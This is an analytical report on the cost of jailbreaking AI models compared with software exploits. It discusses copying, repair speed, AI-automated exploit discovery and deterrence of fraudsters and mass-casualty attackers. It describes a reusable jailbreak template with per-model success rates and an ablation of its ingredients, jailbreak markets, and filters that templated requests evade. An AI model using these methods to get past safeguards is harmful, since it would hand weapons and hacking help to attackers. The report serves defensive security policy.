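FAR.AI's lower bound on D for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is $14,200. If 1,000 people share a jailbreak that cost this much to find, and each uses it once for $0.50, the average cost per person is $14.20 + $0.50, or $14.70. The $0.50 is an assumption, but it is close to the figure of about $0.42 per attempt that Timm and colleagues' bound implies for an attacker who makes 103 attempts with each of 330 variants.

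If the jailbreak cost ten times as much to find, the average would rise to $142.50, but ten times as many users would bring it back to $14.70. As n grows, the average approaches u and the discovery cost hardly matters.

Many users pay only u because they find a working prompt on a public forum, and the person who discovered it bears D. That person may never have wanted to attack anyone. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, many jailbreakers publish their findings on X because the alternative is a bug bounty that may silence them indefinitely. Comparing D with an attacker's gain can't predict whether such people will find a jailbreak.

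Copying also helps explain why FAR.AI needed only $58 per jailbreak of Grok 4.5. Some of the successful attacks used building blocks that anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

### EternalBlue and WannaCry

People copy software exploits too, sometimes with disastrous results. The US National Security Agency (NSA) found a flaw in Microsoft Windows, built an exploit for it, later known as EternalBlue, and kept the flaw secret from Microsoft for more than five years. Then a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the exploit along with other NSA tools.

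The NSA warned Microsoft, which released a fix on March 14, 2017. The Shadow Brokers tried to auction the tools, found no buyer, and published EternalBlue for free on April 14. WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread from computer to computer, struck on May 12, 59 days after the fix. It locked the files on each computer and demanded a ransom.

According to the UK National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other health services, and led to an estimated 19,494 cancelled appointments. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (2018) put the cost to the health service at about £92 million, with £19 million in lost care and £73 million in IT work. The cost figures are rough because they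 rest on assumptions, for example that the attack disrupted 1% of care for a week.

If EternalBlue had cost a hypothetical $1 million to develop, that would be $5 for each of the 200,000 computers WannaCry infected, but WannaCry's developers got the exploit for free.

EternalBlue was no longer a zero-day by then. Most of the infected health service devices ran Windows 7, for which a fix was available, and the health service's IT body had sent alerts in March and April telling organisations to install it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, conceded after the attack in *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* that installing updates can be a "formidable practical challenge" for customers. Another attack, NotPetya, used the exploit in June, and millions of systems were still vulnerable in late 2018.

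Fortune (2017) reported that Smith also blamed governments for stockpiling software flaws and compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles. The comparison understates the problem, since a thief can fire a missile only once, while any number of people can use a copied exploit.

Copying therefore doesn't set jailbreaks apart from software exploits, and the cost of discovering those still keeps many attackers out. One reason is that D and n are connected, since people who spend millions of dollars on an exploit usually keep it secret. EternalBlue spread widely only after its owner lost control of it. Free public jailbreaks for the newest iPhones became rare as they became harder to build, and the same could happen with AI models if finding a jailbreak takes more resources than a hobbyist has. But a single leak, or one expert who publishes a jailbreak for free, is enough to spare everyone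 else the cost of discovery.

### How copied exploits and copied prompts differ

The two kinds of copying differ in ways that partly favour attackers and partly favour defenders.

| | Software exploit | Jailbreak of a model on the developer's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Skill needed to use a copy | Often some technical skill, unless somebody has packaged it | Usually none beyond pasting text |
| Maintenance | Updates break it, and repairs take expert work | Updates break it, but rewording may restore it |
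| Transfer to other targets | Usually limited to one product family | Sometimes works on several companies' models |
| Speed of repair | Depends on when each customer installs the fix | One change protects every copy of the model |
| Visibility to the defender | Low, because the attack runs on the victim's machine | High, because every prompt reaches the developer |

Copying a prompt reduces the skill an attacker needs by less than it seems to, because the attacker still has to judge whether the model's answer is right and act on it. A copied exploit, by contrast, either breaks into the computer or fails. A biologist who reviewed some of the dangerous answers that a jailbreak had drawn from Gemini and Grok models found that the instructions contained extensive usable detail but were sometimes incomplete or scientifically wrong. An attacker who can't spot such errors may waste far more than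 50 cents on each use.

### One prompt on several companies' models

In September 2025, Barton-Cooper adapted a prompt from a safety research project into a template that could carry any harmful request. Getting it to work reliably on one model took two to three hours. The same template worked on three of four leading models with no changes for individual models, which took about three days to confirm.

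Barton-Cooper later tried the template on 23 models from seven companies, using 179 requests about weapons and hacking. Another AI model scored the answers, and only a perfect score counted as a success. The table shows the success rates for eight models, first with extended reasoning off or minimized, then with it on.

| Model | Little or no reasoning | Extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | Not tested |
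| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.4% | 97.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.5% | 99.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99.4% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.1% | 25.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 20.1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 0% | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% |

Three hours of work at $100 an hour would have cost $300 and given anyone with a copy a jailbreak that worked almost every time on models from several companies. Newer models resisted it much better, though the results don't show whether their developers had blocked this template or improved their general safeguards. An average can also hide a serious weakness. Gemini 3.1 Pro complied with about a third of all requests but with 26 of the 29 about hacking.

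A fix that works on one model may fail on another. Barton-Cooper removed the template's ingredients one at a time. Removing the most important one cut the success rate on Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 98 percentage points, but without it the template still worked on 47% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Other people can discover the idea behind a jailbreak prompt even if the prompt itself stays secret. Pliny the Liberator independently published a jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 that relied on a similar idea.

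### How long copied jailbreaks last

Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public prompts to work less well than new ones, because developers block attacks that circulate widely. So they rewrote most of the published techniques for their toolkit, keeping only the underlying mechanism. Their success against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro shows that old mechanisms still work in new wording, but they did not measure how quickly exact copies stop working.

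The bug-bounty programme 0DIN runs its whole catalogue of known jailbreaks against every new model. In 0DIN's *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, Hall (2026) reports that 130 of them worked on Anthropic's Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 count is a minimum, because the June suspension cut the test short.

In 0DIN's catalogue, 130 jailbreaks worked on Opus 4.7 and 91 worked on Opus 4.8, so at most 70% survived the move. The true share is lower if 0DIN added new jailbreaks to the catalogue in between. In the earlier model of attackers who wait, saving a jailbreak for a release that doubles capability is worthwhile only if the jailbreak has more than a 50% chance of surviving. The survival rate may have been above 50% for the move to Opus 4.8, but it was probably below that for the move to Fable 5, where testing found only 11 working jailbreaks, equal to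 12% of 91. A complete test would have found more.

Hall does not give the size of the catalogue, so readers cannot calculate what share of known jailbreaks worked on each model. The size also affects the cost to an attacker who tries known jailbreaks in random order. If the catalogue held 1,000 jailbreaks and 11 of them worked, the attacker would need about 83 tries on average to find one, or about $42 at 50 cents per try.

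That is far below $14,200, but the two figures measure different things. None of FAR.AI's 1,500 variants was a universal jailbreak of Opus 4.8, the model on which 0DIN counted 91 successes. Most of those 91 are therefore probably narrow, or work on subjects that Anthropic guards less closely than weapons and hacking. 0DIN also sells tools for testing models against known jailbreaks, so it has a reason to emphasise how many still work.

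### Buying a jailbreak

Some people would rather buy a jailbreak than search for one. In June 2026, shortly after the launch of Fable 5, the security company ZeroFox looked for offers on criminal forums and the messaging app Telegram. Its report *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) describes a forum user who said Telegram channels and bots were selling jailbreak prompts cheaply. One Telegram user claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly all major models, including Opus 4.8, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, but listed no prices.

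ZeroFox found no Telegram offers of jailbreaks for Fable 5 or Mythos 5. But the day after Fable 5's launch, a Russian-speaking forum user claimed to have bypassed its restrictions on security topics and shared the complete jailbreak file with an explanation of its method. ZeroFox did not report testing any of these jailbreaks, so they may not work.

Even a jailbreak that was expensive to find could sell for little. A seller who spent $14,200 and expects 100 buyers has to charge $142 each to break even, but the first buyer can resell the same text for $10. Buyers also have trouble judging quality, because a seller can't show them the prompt before they pay without letting them copy it, and buyers who suspect fraud will offer little. The price of a phone exploit sold exclusively to one government roughly reflects how hard it was to find, but the price of a widely sold prompt mostly reflects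 how easy it is to copy. That makes the prompt's price a poor measure of a model's security.

A seller can avoid being undercut by selling the model's answers and keeping the prompt secret, for example through a bot that forwards customers' requests. This makes the service easier for the AI developer to shut down, because all the traffic comes from the seller's accounts. The seller can buy new accounts, but that adds to the cost per use.

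Jailbreaks also spread without a market. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking techniques. People who have learned a technique can often adapt when a developer blocks a particular prompt.

### Repairing a model for everyone at once

Developers' strongest reply to the objection that many users can copy one jailbreak is that they see every request to a model on their own servers and can block the jailbreak for everyone at once. Microsoft could not do this in 2017, because each customer had to install its fix. Davies describes how AISI's testers helped OpenAI block attacks on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.

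WannaCry shows what a central repair can achieve. On the evening of May 12, a security researcher activated a "kill switch" in the program, and it stopped locking computers around the world. Of the 34 English health trusts that WannaCry locked out of their devices, 29 were in two regions. The health service explained that the attack had reached those regions early in the day, before the researcher acted, so which hospitals lost their computers seems to have depended on how early the attack reached them.

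How much a central repair limits copying depends on how soon the developer notices the jailbreak and how long the fix then takes. Suppose each use has a probability q of alerting the developer, people use the jailbreak r times a day, and the fix takes t days once the developer knows. The expected number of uses before the jailbreak stops working is roughly

1/q + r × t.

If q is 0.1%, r is 100 and t is three days, people use the jailbreak about 1,000 times before the developer notices and 300 times while the developer is working on a fix. Raising q to 1% cuts the total from about 1,300 to 400, and most of the remaining misuse then happens during the work on the fix.

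Copying makes a jailbreak easier to notice, because many accounts send nearly the same text. But a developer can record every prompt without recognising that one of them is a jailbreak. A first filter on Grok models blocked 30% to 41% of the harmful requests that Barton-Cooper sent directly, but none of those sent with the template. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 blocked all 179 templated requests when its reasoning was switched on, possibly because another system was monitoring that reasoning.

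Developers must also act on what they learn. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. In FAR.AI's experience, though, companies dispute how serious the jailbreak is, set their own timetable and don't guarantee a fix. Some companies fixed the jailbreak Barton-Cooper reported, while others released new models that were still vulnerable. Fear of lawsuits may be part of the reason, since a record that a company knew about a danger could later help people who sue it for negligence.

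When a jailbreak works on several companies' models, attackers can keep using it until the slowest company fixes it. A company that fixes it within a day protects its own model, but attackers can use the same prompt on the model of a competitor that needs a month. Nobody can repair the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

A repair costs attackers more when it blocks a jailbreak's underlying mechanism than when it blocks only the current wording. Suppose the 1,000 people who share the $14,200 jailbreak face ten repairs in turn. If each repair blocks only the wording, and somebody restores the jailbreak with three hours of work at $100 an hour, the ten repairs add $3,000 in total and raise the average cost per user from $14.70 to $17.70. If each repair blocks the mechanism, so that somebody has to make a new $14,200 discovery every time, the average rises to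 $156.70.

### What to measure besides discovery cost

Testers who report only the cost of discovering a jailbreak leave out most of what determines the cost to someone who copies it. The cost per use should include everything a person who already has the prompt spends to get one usable answer, including failed attempts, closed accounts and time spent checking for errors. Testers could measure this by giving working jailbreaks to inexperienced people and recording what they spend.

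Spread means both how many people use a jailbreak and how many models it works on. Independent testers can measure how well a prompt transfers between models, as Barton-Cooper did. Only developers can count the accounts that use a technique, because they hold the logs.

Repair time should be measured from the first use in the developer's logs until simple rewordings of the prompt also fail. Counting from the first report would leave out the time taken to detect the jailbreak. Outside testers could estimate repair time by retrying published jailbreaks every week and plotting the share that still work, much as RAND did for zero-days. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want their proposed clearinghouse to publish the repair time for each model.

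These measurements can reverse a ranking of models based on discovery cost. Suppose a jailbreak of model A costs $14,200 to find and the model's developer takes 30 days to block it, while a jailbreak of model B costs $1,000 to find and is blocked in one day. If 100 new people a day each use the current jailbreak once, at 50 cents a use, 3,000 people share the cost of breaking model A and pay an average of $5.23 each. Only 100 people share the cost of each jailbreak of model B, so they pay an average of $10.50 each. Finding a new jailbreak of model B every day also costs $30,000 over the 30 days, more than twice the discovery cost for model A.

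## AI systems that search for exploits and jailbreaks

This year's estimate of what it costs to find an exploit or jailbreak may be far too high next year, because AI models are taking over the search. They already find software bugs and write working exploits for them, which until recently required scarce experts. If AI makes exploits cheap, software security becomes a weaker guide to AI safeguards, because the comparison assumes that well-defended products stay expensive to break into.

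### What an attack is worth to a criminal

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, give a simple formula for attackers who want money:

value = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the vulnerability and building the exploit.

This is the break-even condition in another form. Profit per victim is v − u, the number of victims is N, and the cost is D.

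The formula explains why criminals concentrate on popular software even though it is better protected. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less. Suppose an attacker can reach a tenth of a program's users and make $10 from each. With invented costs, the values are:

| Target | Victims | Cost of the exploit | Value of the attack |
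|---|---|---|---|
| Popular program, human expert | 1,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $8,000,000 |
| Rare program, human expert | 1,000 | $50,000 | −$40,000 |
| Rare program, AI model | 1,000 | $2,000 | $8,000 |

The rare program becomes worth attacking once an exploit costs less than $10,000. If each exploit costs $2,000, an attacker who attacks 1,000 such programs earns as much as from the popular one. Small programs that were safe because nobody bothered to attack them lose that protection.

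AI can also raise the profit per victim by searching stolen files for the most valuable information. Carlini and colleagues tried this on half a million emails from the energy company Enron. A language model found over 600 passwords, about twice as many as a conventional search tool, but it cost $60 to $100 to run, compared with $1.50 for the search tool. They estimated that the model was the better choice if a password was worth more than 40 cents. They expected the cost to keep falling, since the small model GPT-4o mini was already more precise than the original GPT-4 at a hundredth of the price.

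Attackers who use AI models to find exploits can still profit when the models make some errors. If 10% of exploits fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses about 10% of the value. But in May 2025, Carlini and colleagues thought AI models were still worse than experts at finding and exploiting flaws, so they expected the models to matter mainly for attacks on poorly defended software.

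### What Mythos Preview changed

That assessment was out of date within a year. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, and gave it only to selected organisations. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an earlier experiment, Opus 4.6 succeeded in exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts. When the experiment was repeated with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits. These attacked one part of Firefox without the browser's sandbox, so they were not complete attacks. In a separate case, the model chained four vulnerabilities into a browser exploit that did escape the sandbox. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for exploits in the evening and had a working one by morning.

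Anthropic has published some of the costs. The Windows figure comes from *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (2026), in which Xiao, Abbott and colleagues gave the model 21 recent security fixes and asked it to attack the flaws those fixes address.

| Task | Cost of using the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search the operating system OpenBSD | Under $20,000 for 1,000 runs | A 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings |
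| Search the video software FFmpeg | About $10,000 for several hundred runs | A 16-year-old flaw and several others |
| Exploit a known Linux flaw | Under $1,000 | One exploit |
| Exploit a harder pair of known Linux flaws | Under $2,000 | One exploit |
| Exploit 21 known Windows flaws | $15,700 | Eight exploits, about $2,000 each |

The run that found the old OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which of the 1,000 runs would succeed, so the discovery cost has to include the failed runs, as c/p does.

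These prices leave out human work. Early users still had to direct the models and check their results, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). The prices also can't be compared with the millions that brokers offer for phone exploits, because the Linux and Windows exploits give full control to someone who can already run programs on the machine, which is only one step in a longer attack.

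Anthropic also sells the models it was describing. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model builds exploits, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months).

The gain in finding vulnerabilities was much less clear. Twenty-one large software organisations reported 142% more vulnerabilities rated severe in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million of free usage for the search, and more searching finds more bugs even if the model is no better at it. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked tool for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview gave them five reports, only one of which identified a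 real vulnerability, and it was minor. Epoch AI suggests that the practical advantage may be fewer false alarms, which saves people time.

### Tedious obstacles and hard barriers

Carlini and colleagues' Mythos Preview assessment distinguishes protections that make an attack tedious from those that stop it unless the attacker finds another flaw. An AI model can work through tedious steps quickly and cheaply, so the first kind may lose much of its value. The second kind held up better. Mythos Preview found flaws in the Linux kernel that an outsider could trigger over a network, but even after several thousand scans, Linux's layered defences kept it from exploiting any of them remotely.

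OpenAI saw a similar limit in GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. The model spent days attacking widely used, well-protected software and found promising flaws, but it never built a complete exploit. OpenAI attributes this to the model's poor judgement about which flaws to pursue.

Expert hours and dollar prices don't show what kind of obstacle an attacker faced. A jailbreak might take a person 40 hours because it requires trying hundreds of tedious variations, which an automated attacker may soon be able to do overnight. Persistence helps much less if the jailbreak took 40 hours because several independent monitors all have to fail at once.

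### Exploits in hours, fixes in weeks

A published fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to locate the flaw. Exploiting the flaw used to take weeks. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 such flaws. Given 18 Firefox fixes, the AI model Mythos Preview built its first exploit in under an hour and eight within about 12 hours. The fixes had appeared in Firefox's public source code a median of 19 days before users received them. Microsoft's automatic update service for Windows typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of enrolled devices.

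Developing an exploit faster lowers its cost and also increases the number of potential victims. Suppose half of the remaining vulnerable machines install a fix each week. An exploit that is ready after a day can reach 91% of the machines that were vulnerable at the start, while one that takes 30 days can reach only 5%, so the faster attacker has about 18 times as many potential victims.

Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, so that defenders could find bugs in their software before attackers did. By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 severe vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

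Open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, have been much slower. Anthropic keeps a public count of the vulnerabilities it reports to them. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
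| Fixed, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| No known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of reported vulnerabilities without a fix tripled, even though the share with a fix doubled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 vulnerabilities a day and learned of about three fixes a day. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic reported no more.

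The real backlog may be smaller because Anthropic misses some fixes and some of its reports are wrong or exaggerated. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) says the curl project rejected 19 of 34 published reports. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same findings. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the count leaves out everything Anthropic's partners fix in their own software.

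Attackers have made little use of these flaws so far. VulnCheck traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and knew of two that attackers had exploited.

The delay comes largely from people's limited time. A severe bug takes two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a GitHub and Microsoft trial in which staff cut thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports before sending them to six projects. Companies that control their own code move faster. In three weeks, customers of one Anthropic security tool used it to fix over 2,100 vulnerabilities.

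### Will defenders or attackers gain more?

Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic expect defenders to win in the long run, after a difficult transition. Developers can run the same searches as attackers before they release a program, and no attacker can exploit a bug they have already removed. People once worried that automated testing tools would help attackers, but those tools are now a standard part of defence.

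In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier agrees that this could happen with new software but is less sure about old software. Many internet-connected devices have no security team, and some cannot accept updates. He also doubts that AI will fix flaws as easily as it finds them, because a fix must not break anything else. Attackers would then concentrate on whatever defenders can't fix.

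Much depends on whether developers fix bugs faster than they add them. If a program has 100 bugs that AI can find, and its developers fix 20 a month while adding five, the bugs will be gone in about seven months. If the developers add 25 a month, the bugs will never run out. Schneier notes that AI-written programs are currently full of vulnerabilities, and Dullien had the same worry about human programmers in 2017.

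Experience with Glasswing so far supports both forecasts, but for different software. Mozilla has the staff to fix the vulnerabilities found in Firefox and can update its users automatically, so breaking into the browser may well become harder again. In a small open-source project with a backlog of reports, vulnerabilities are already being found faster than they are fixed. Software remains a useful model for AI safeguards mainly where someone keeps paying to defend it.

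### Searching for jailbreaks by machine

AI developers also automate the search for jailbreaks. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent over 700,000 hours of Nvidia A100 processor time looking for universal jailbreaks. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, the search cost about $1 million.

OpenAI tested the best jailbreak it found on a large set of hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of them with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, an attacker using the jailbreak could solve 10.0% of the tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, that share fell to zero.

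The zero applies only to that jailbreak, and human testers at UK AISI still found others, often within hours. The cost of finding a jailbreak can't be calculated from the $1 million, because OpenAI does not report how many the search found or how early the best one appeared. For that money, OpenAI removed one strong jailbreak, and perhaps similar ones, before attackers could use them.

Published costs of automated attacks range from a few cents of computing per request on small open-weight models to more than $14,200, FAR.AI's lower bound for a universal jailbreak of the strongest commercial models.

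Automated searching may favour defenders more with closed AI models than with software, because the developer can block the jailbreaks it finds for every user at once. Attackers also can't search a closed model in private, the way they can search a copy of Firefox.

Safeguards also affect the price of software exploits, because a criminal may have to jailbreak a model to get it to write them. If a jailbreak costs $14,200, an attacker loses $6,200 by attacking just one of the rare programs that were worth $8,000 each to attack, but earns $1,800 by attacking two and about $786,000 by attacking 100. The safeguards deter an attacker with one small target, but to stop one with a long list, the developer has to detect and block the jailbreak early. The attacker also has no reason to pay for a jailbreak if an open-weight model can write the exploits.

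Open-weight models are catching up. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and promised to release its weights. Vauda's *Failure got cheap* reports that the model scored 84.5 on a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities, compared with 83.8 for Mythos 5. Epoch AI had already warned that the best models were near the maximum on this test, so similar scores don't show equal skill. On a harder test of building exploits, GLM-5.3 was about 20 points behind.

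### Why a price target needs a date

Someone who sets a minimum price for jailbreaking a model has to say when the price applies. If the price starts at P₀ and halves every h months, then after t months it is

P(t) = P₀ × 2^(−t/h).

A price of $14,200 that halves every six months falls to about $890 in two years. The table shows how much the final price depends on the halving time. All three halving times are invented, since nobody has measured a real one for jailbreaks.

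| Halving time | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $3,550 | $890 |
| 12 months | $7,100 | $3,550 |
| 24 months | $10,000 | $7,100 |

Attackers' tools are improving quickly, which is good reason to expect some decline. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the hacking ability of AI models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. These doubling times can't be used as h, however, because they describe how quickly models improve at hacking tasks, and a model that is twice as capable does not necessarily find jailbreaks at half the cost.

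The formula also assumes the safeguards stay the same while attackers improve. This is realistic for open-weight models and for closed models whose developers don't update the safeguards. The growing number of hours UK AISI needed for biological jailbreaks suggests that a developer can hold the price steady or raise it by continuing to strengthen its safeguards.

A useful target would therefore state a minimum cost to jailbreak the model, the attack tools it assumes and the date of the next test. If the cost of a jailbreak halves every six months, a model that costs $14,200 to jailbreak today would fall below a $10,000 minimum in about three months, and annual testing would leave this undetected for most of the year. For the cost to stay above $10,000 for two years without any improvement to the safeguards, it would have to be $160,000 at release.

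## Fraud and mass-casualty attacks: when a high price deters

A jailbreak that costs $10,000 to find will deter some attackers but not others. A fraudster who earns $200 per use makes a profit only by using it more than 50 times before the developer fixes the model. A group that wants to kill a large number of people doesn't need to make a profit, so the price deters it only if it can't raise the $10,000.

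In the terms of the break-even condition, the fraudster goes ahead if

N × (v − u) > D,

while the group, with a budget of B, can go ahead if

B ≥ D + N × u.

The value of each use, v, appears only in the fraudster's condition, so the developer can deter the fraudster without raising the price. If faster repairs cut the number of uses from 80 to 40, the fraudster's $6,000 profit becomes a $2,000 loss.

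### Budgets and patience

Faster repairs also hinder the group, but only if its work takes longer than a jailbreak lasts. OpenAI expects work on biological weapons to take that long. In its threat model for GPT-5.6, it assumes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help with problems at many stages, so frequent refusals and bans would slow the work down. If a project takes a year and each jailbreak lasts a month, the group needs 12 jailbreaks, which cost $120,000 at $10,000 each. If finding each one takes two weeks, the group also spends nearly six months searching, which deters groups that have the money but lack the patience.

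The $10,000 cost is an average, so it would not screen out every group with less money to spend. As with FAR.AI's bound, some searches would cost far less, and about one group in ten would find a jailbreak for $1,000 or less.

### Why so many possible crimes never happen

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) asked why most internet users escape harm even though many choose weak passwords and ignore security advice. They argued that a criminal who attacks people in bulk must profit on average across everyone attacked, including those on whom the attack fails.

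Some people use their dog's name as their banking password. Florêncio and Herley suppose that 1% of users do this, that a program can discover the dog's name for 1%, and that it can discover the bank username for 1%. The attack then opens one account per million people. If that account holds $100, the criminal earns a hundredth of a cent per person attacked, and has to share it with anyone else who tries the same attack. The people with bad passwords are safe because there are too few of them to make the attack worthwhile.

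A thief who gets into a bank account must also get the money out. Herley (2016) points out in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on in a form that can't be reversed. Each mule is useful only once or twice, and the shortage of mules limits this kind of theft more than any shortage of stolen passwords.

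Many frauds may therefore be close to unprofitable already, and a small extra cost could stop them. For frauds aimed at huge numbers of people, the cost per use matters more than the discovery cost. A scam that takes $200 from one in every 10,000 people it contacts earns an average of two cents per message. It would earn back a $10,000 discovery cost after 500,000 messages, but a safeguard that added three cents to the cost of each message would make it unprofitable at any scale. Herley suggests exploring such small charges because they grow with the number of victims.

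Some scams have stayed small because a person has to manipulate each victim individually. A jailbroken model that can talk to the victims instead removes most of that labour, so getting past the model's safeguards may be the main cost left.

### Attackers who do not want money

Florêncio and Herley exclude attackers who want revenge or fame from their model, and much of their reasoning also fails for ideological attackers. A terrorist might be satisfied with one success in a million attempts, a rate that would bankrupt a thief. Ideological attackers don't need money mules, and a rival's success doesn't reduce the value of their own.

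Part of the argument does apply to mass-casualty attacks. Florêncio and Herley observe that some attacks never happen because a cheaper one achieves the same result. Ideological groups also have limited money and people, so they have reason to compare a jailbreak with other ways of reaching their goal, including using a less well-guarded model. A high price may push a group towards a cruder weapon that kills fewer people, but it won't redirect a group that is set on one particular weapon and can afford it.

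The jailbreak is also only part of what an attack costs, so a given jailbreak price raises the cost of cheap crimes proportionally more. A $10,000 jailbreak would add 5% to the cost of building a weapon that requires $200,000 of equipment and materials, but it would make a scam that costs $500 to set up 21 times as expensive.

### Expected Harm

Developers seem to protect their models least against requests that are cheap to carry out. Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, argue that safety tests should consider how easily somebody could act on an answer as well as how bad the result would be. They define

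expected harm = severity × probability that the user carries out the harm, given the model's answer.

They estimate that probability from the execution cost, which covers the expertise, equipment, time and legal obstacles involved. An AI model rated the severity and execution cost of requests on scales that go up to 5, and people checked a sample of the cost ratings.

Harmful requests in two large collections of real conversations had average execution costs of only 1.35 and 1.13. The average was about 1.5 times as high in four widely used safety benchmarks, so the benchmarks overrepresent schemes that are difficult to carry out.

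Chen and colleagues then measured how often one of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models complied with the requests in one benchmark. Among requests with a severity of 3, it complied with 34.4% of those that were easiest to carry out and none of the hardest. Ideally, it would refuse the easy ones more often than the hard ones, since at equal severity they are more likely to lead to harm.

To look for a cause, Chen and colleagues trained a simple detector on the internal signals of a small Llama model to recognise when the model was about to refuse. The detector's score rose from about 10 for the mildest requests to about 80 for the most severe. It showed no steady trend with execution cost, scoring about 62 at the lowest cost, in the low 40s at somewhat higher costs and about 80 at the highest. They conclude that models respond to severity but largely not to execution cost. Both experiments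 used open-weight models without separate safety classifiers, so commercial systems may behave differently.

The metric is useful for setting priorities among everyday harms, but a five-point scale is badly suited to catastrophes. The expected loss is $20 for a scam that would cost its victim $200 and has a 10% chance of going ahead, but $10,000 for a biological attack that would do $10 billion of damage and has a one-in-a-million chance.

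| | Scam | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Severity on a five-point scale | 1 | 5 |
| Expected harm on that scale | 0.1 | 0.000005 |
| Damage | $200 | $10 billion |
| Expected damage | $20 | $10,000 |

On the five-point scale, the scam is 20,000 times worse than the biological attack, but in dollars the attack is 500 times worse. The probability of execution also differs enormously between people. The group that matters is one with a laboratory, because it may be able to make a weapon that nearly everyone who uses a chatbot cannot.

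### What a jailbreak delivers

An attacker who pays $10,000 for a jailbreak may get worse answers than the model normally gives. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss. Nobody can easily check whether instructions for a weapon are correct, so they made models refuse harmless questions in mathematics and biology, used jailbreaks to get past the refusals, and marked the answers. They define the jailbreak tax as

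(normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy,

counting only questions that the jailbroken model answered. If a model normally gets 90% right and a jailbreak reduces this to 45%, the tax is 50%.

"The Jailbreak Tax" tested eight kinds of attack on three sizes of Llama 3.1 and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest loss of accuracy was 92%, in mathematics, while some attacks barely reduced accuracy. Attacks that got past refusals about equally often could differ greatly in how useful the answers were, so the success rate alone was a poor guide to what an attacker gained. If a model that would otherwise always be right loses 92% of its accuracy, an attacker needs an average of 12.5 answers to get a correct one, and has to recognise it.

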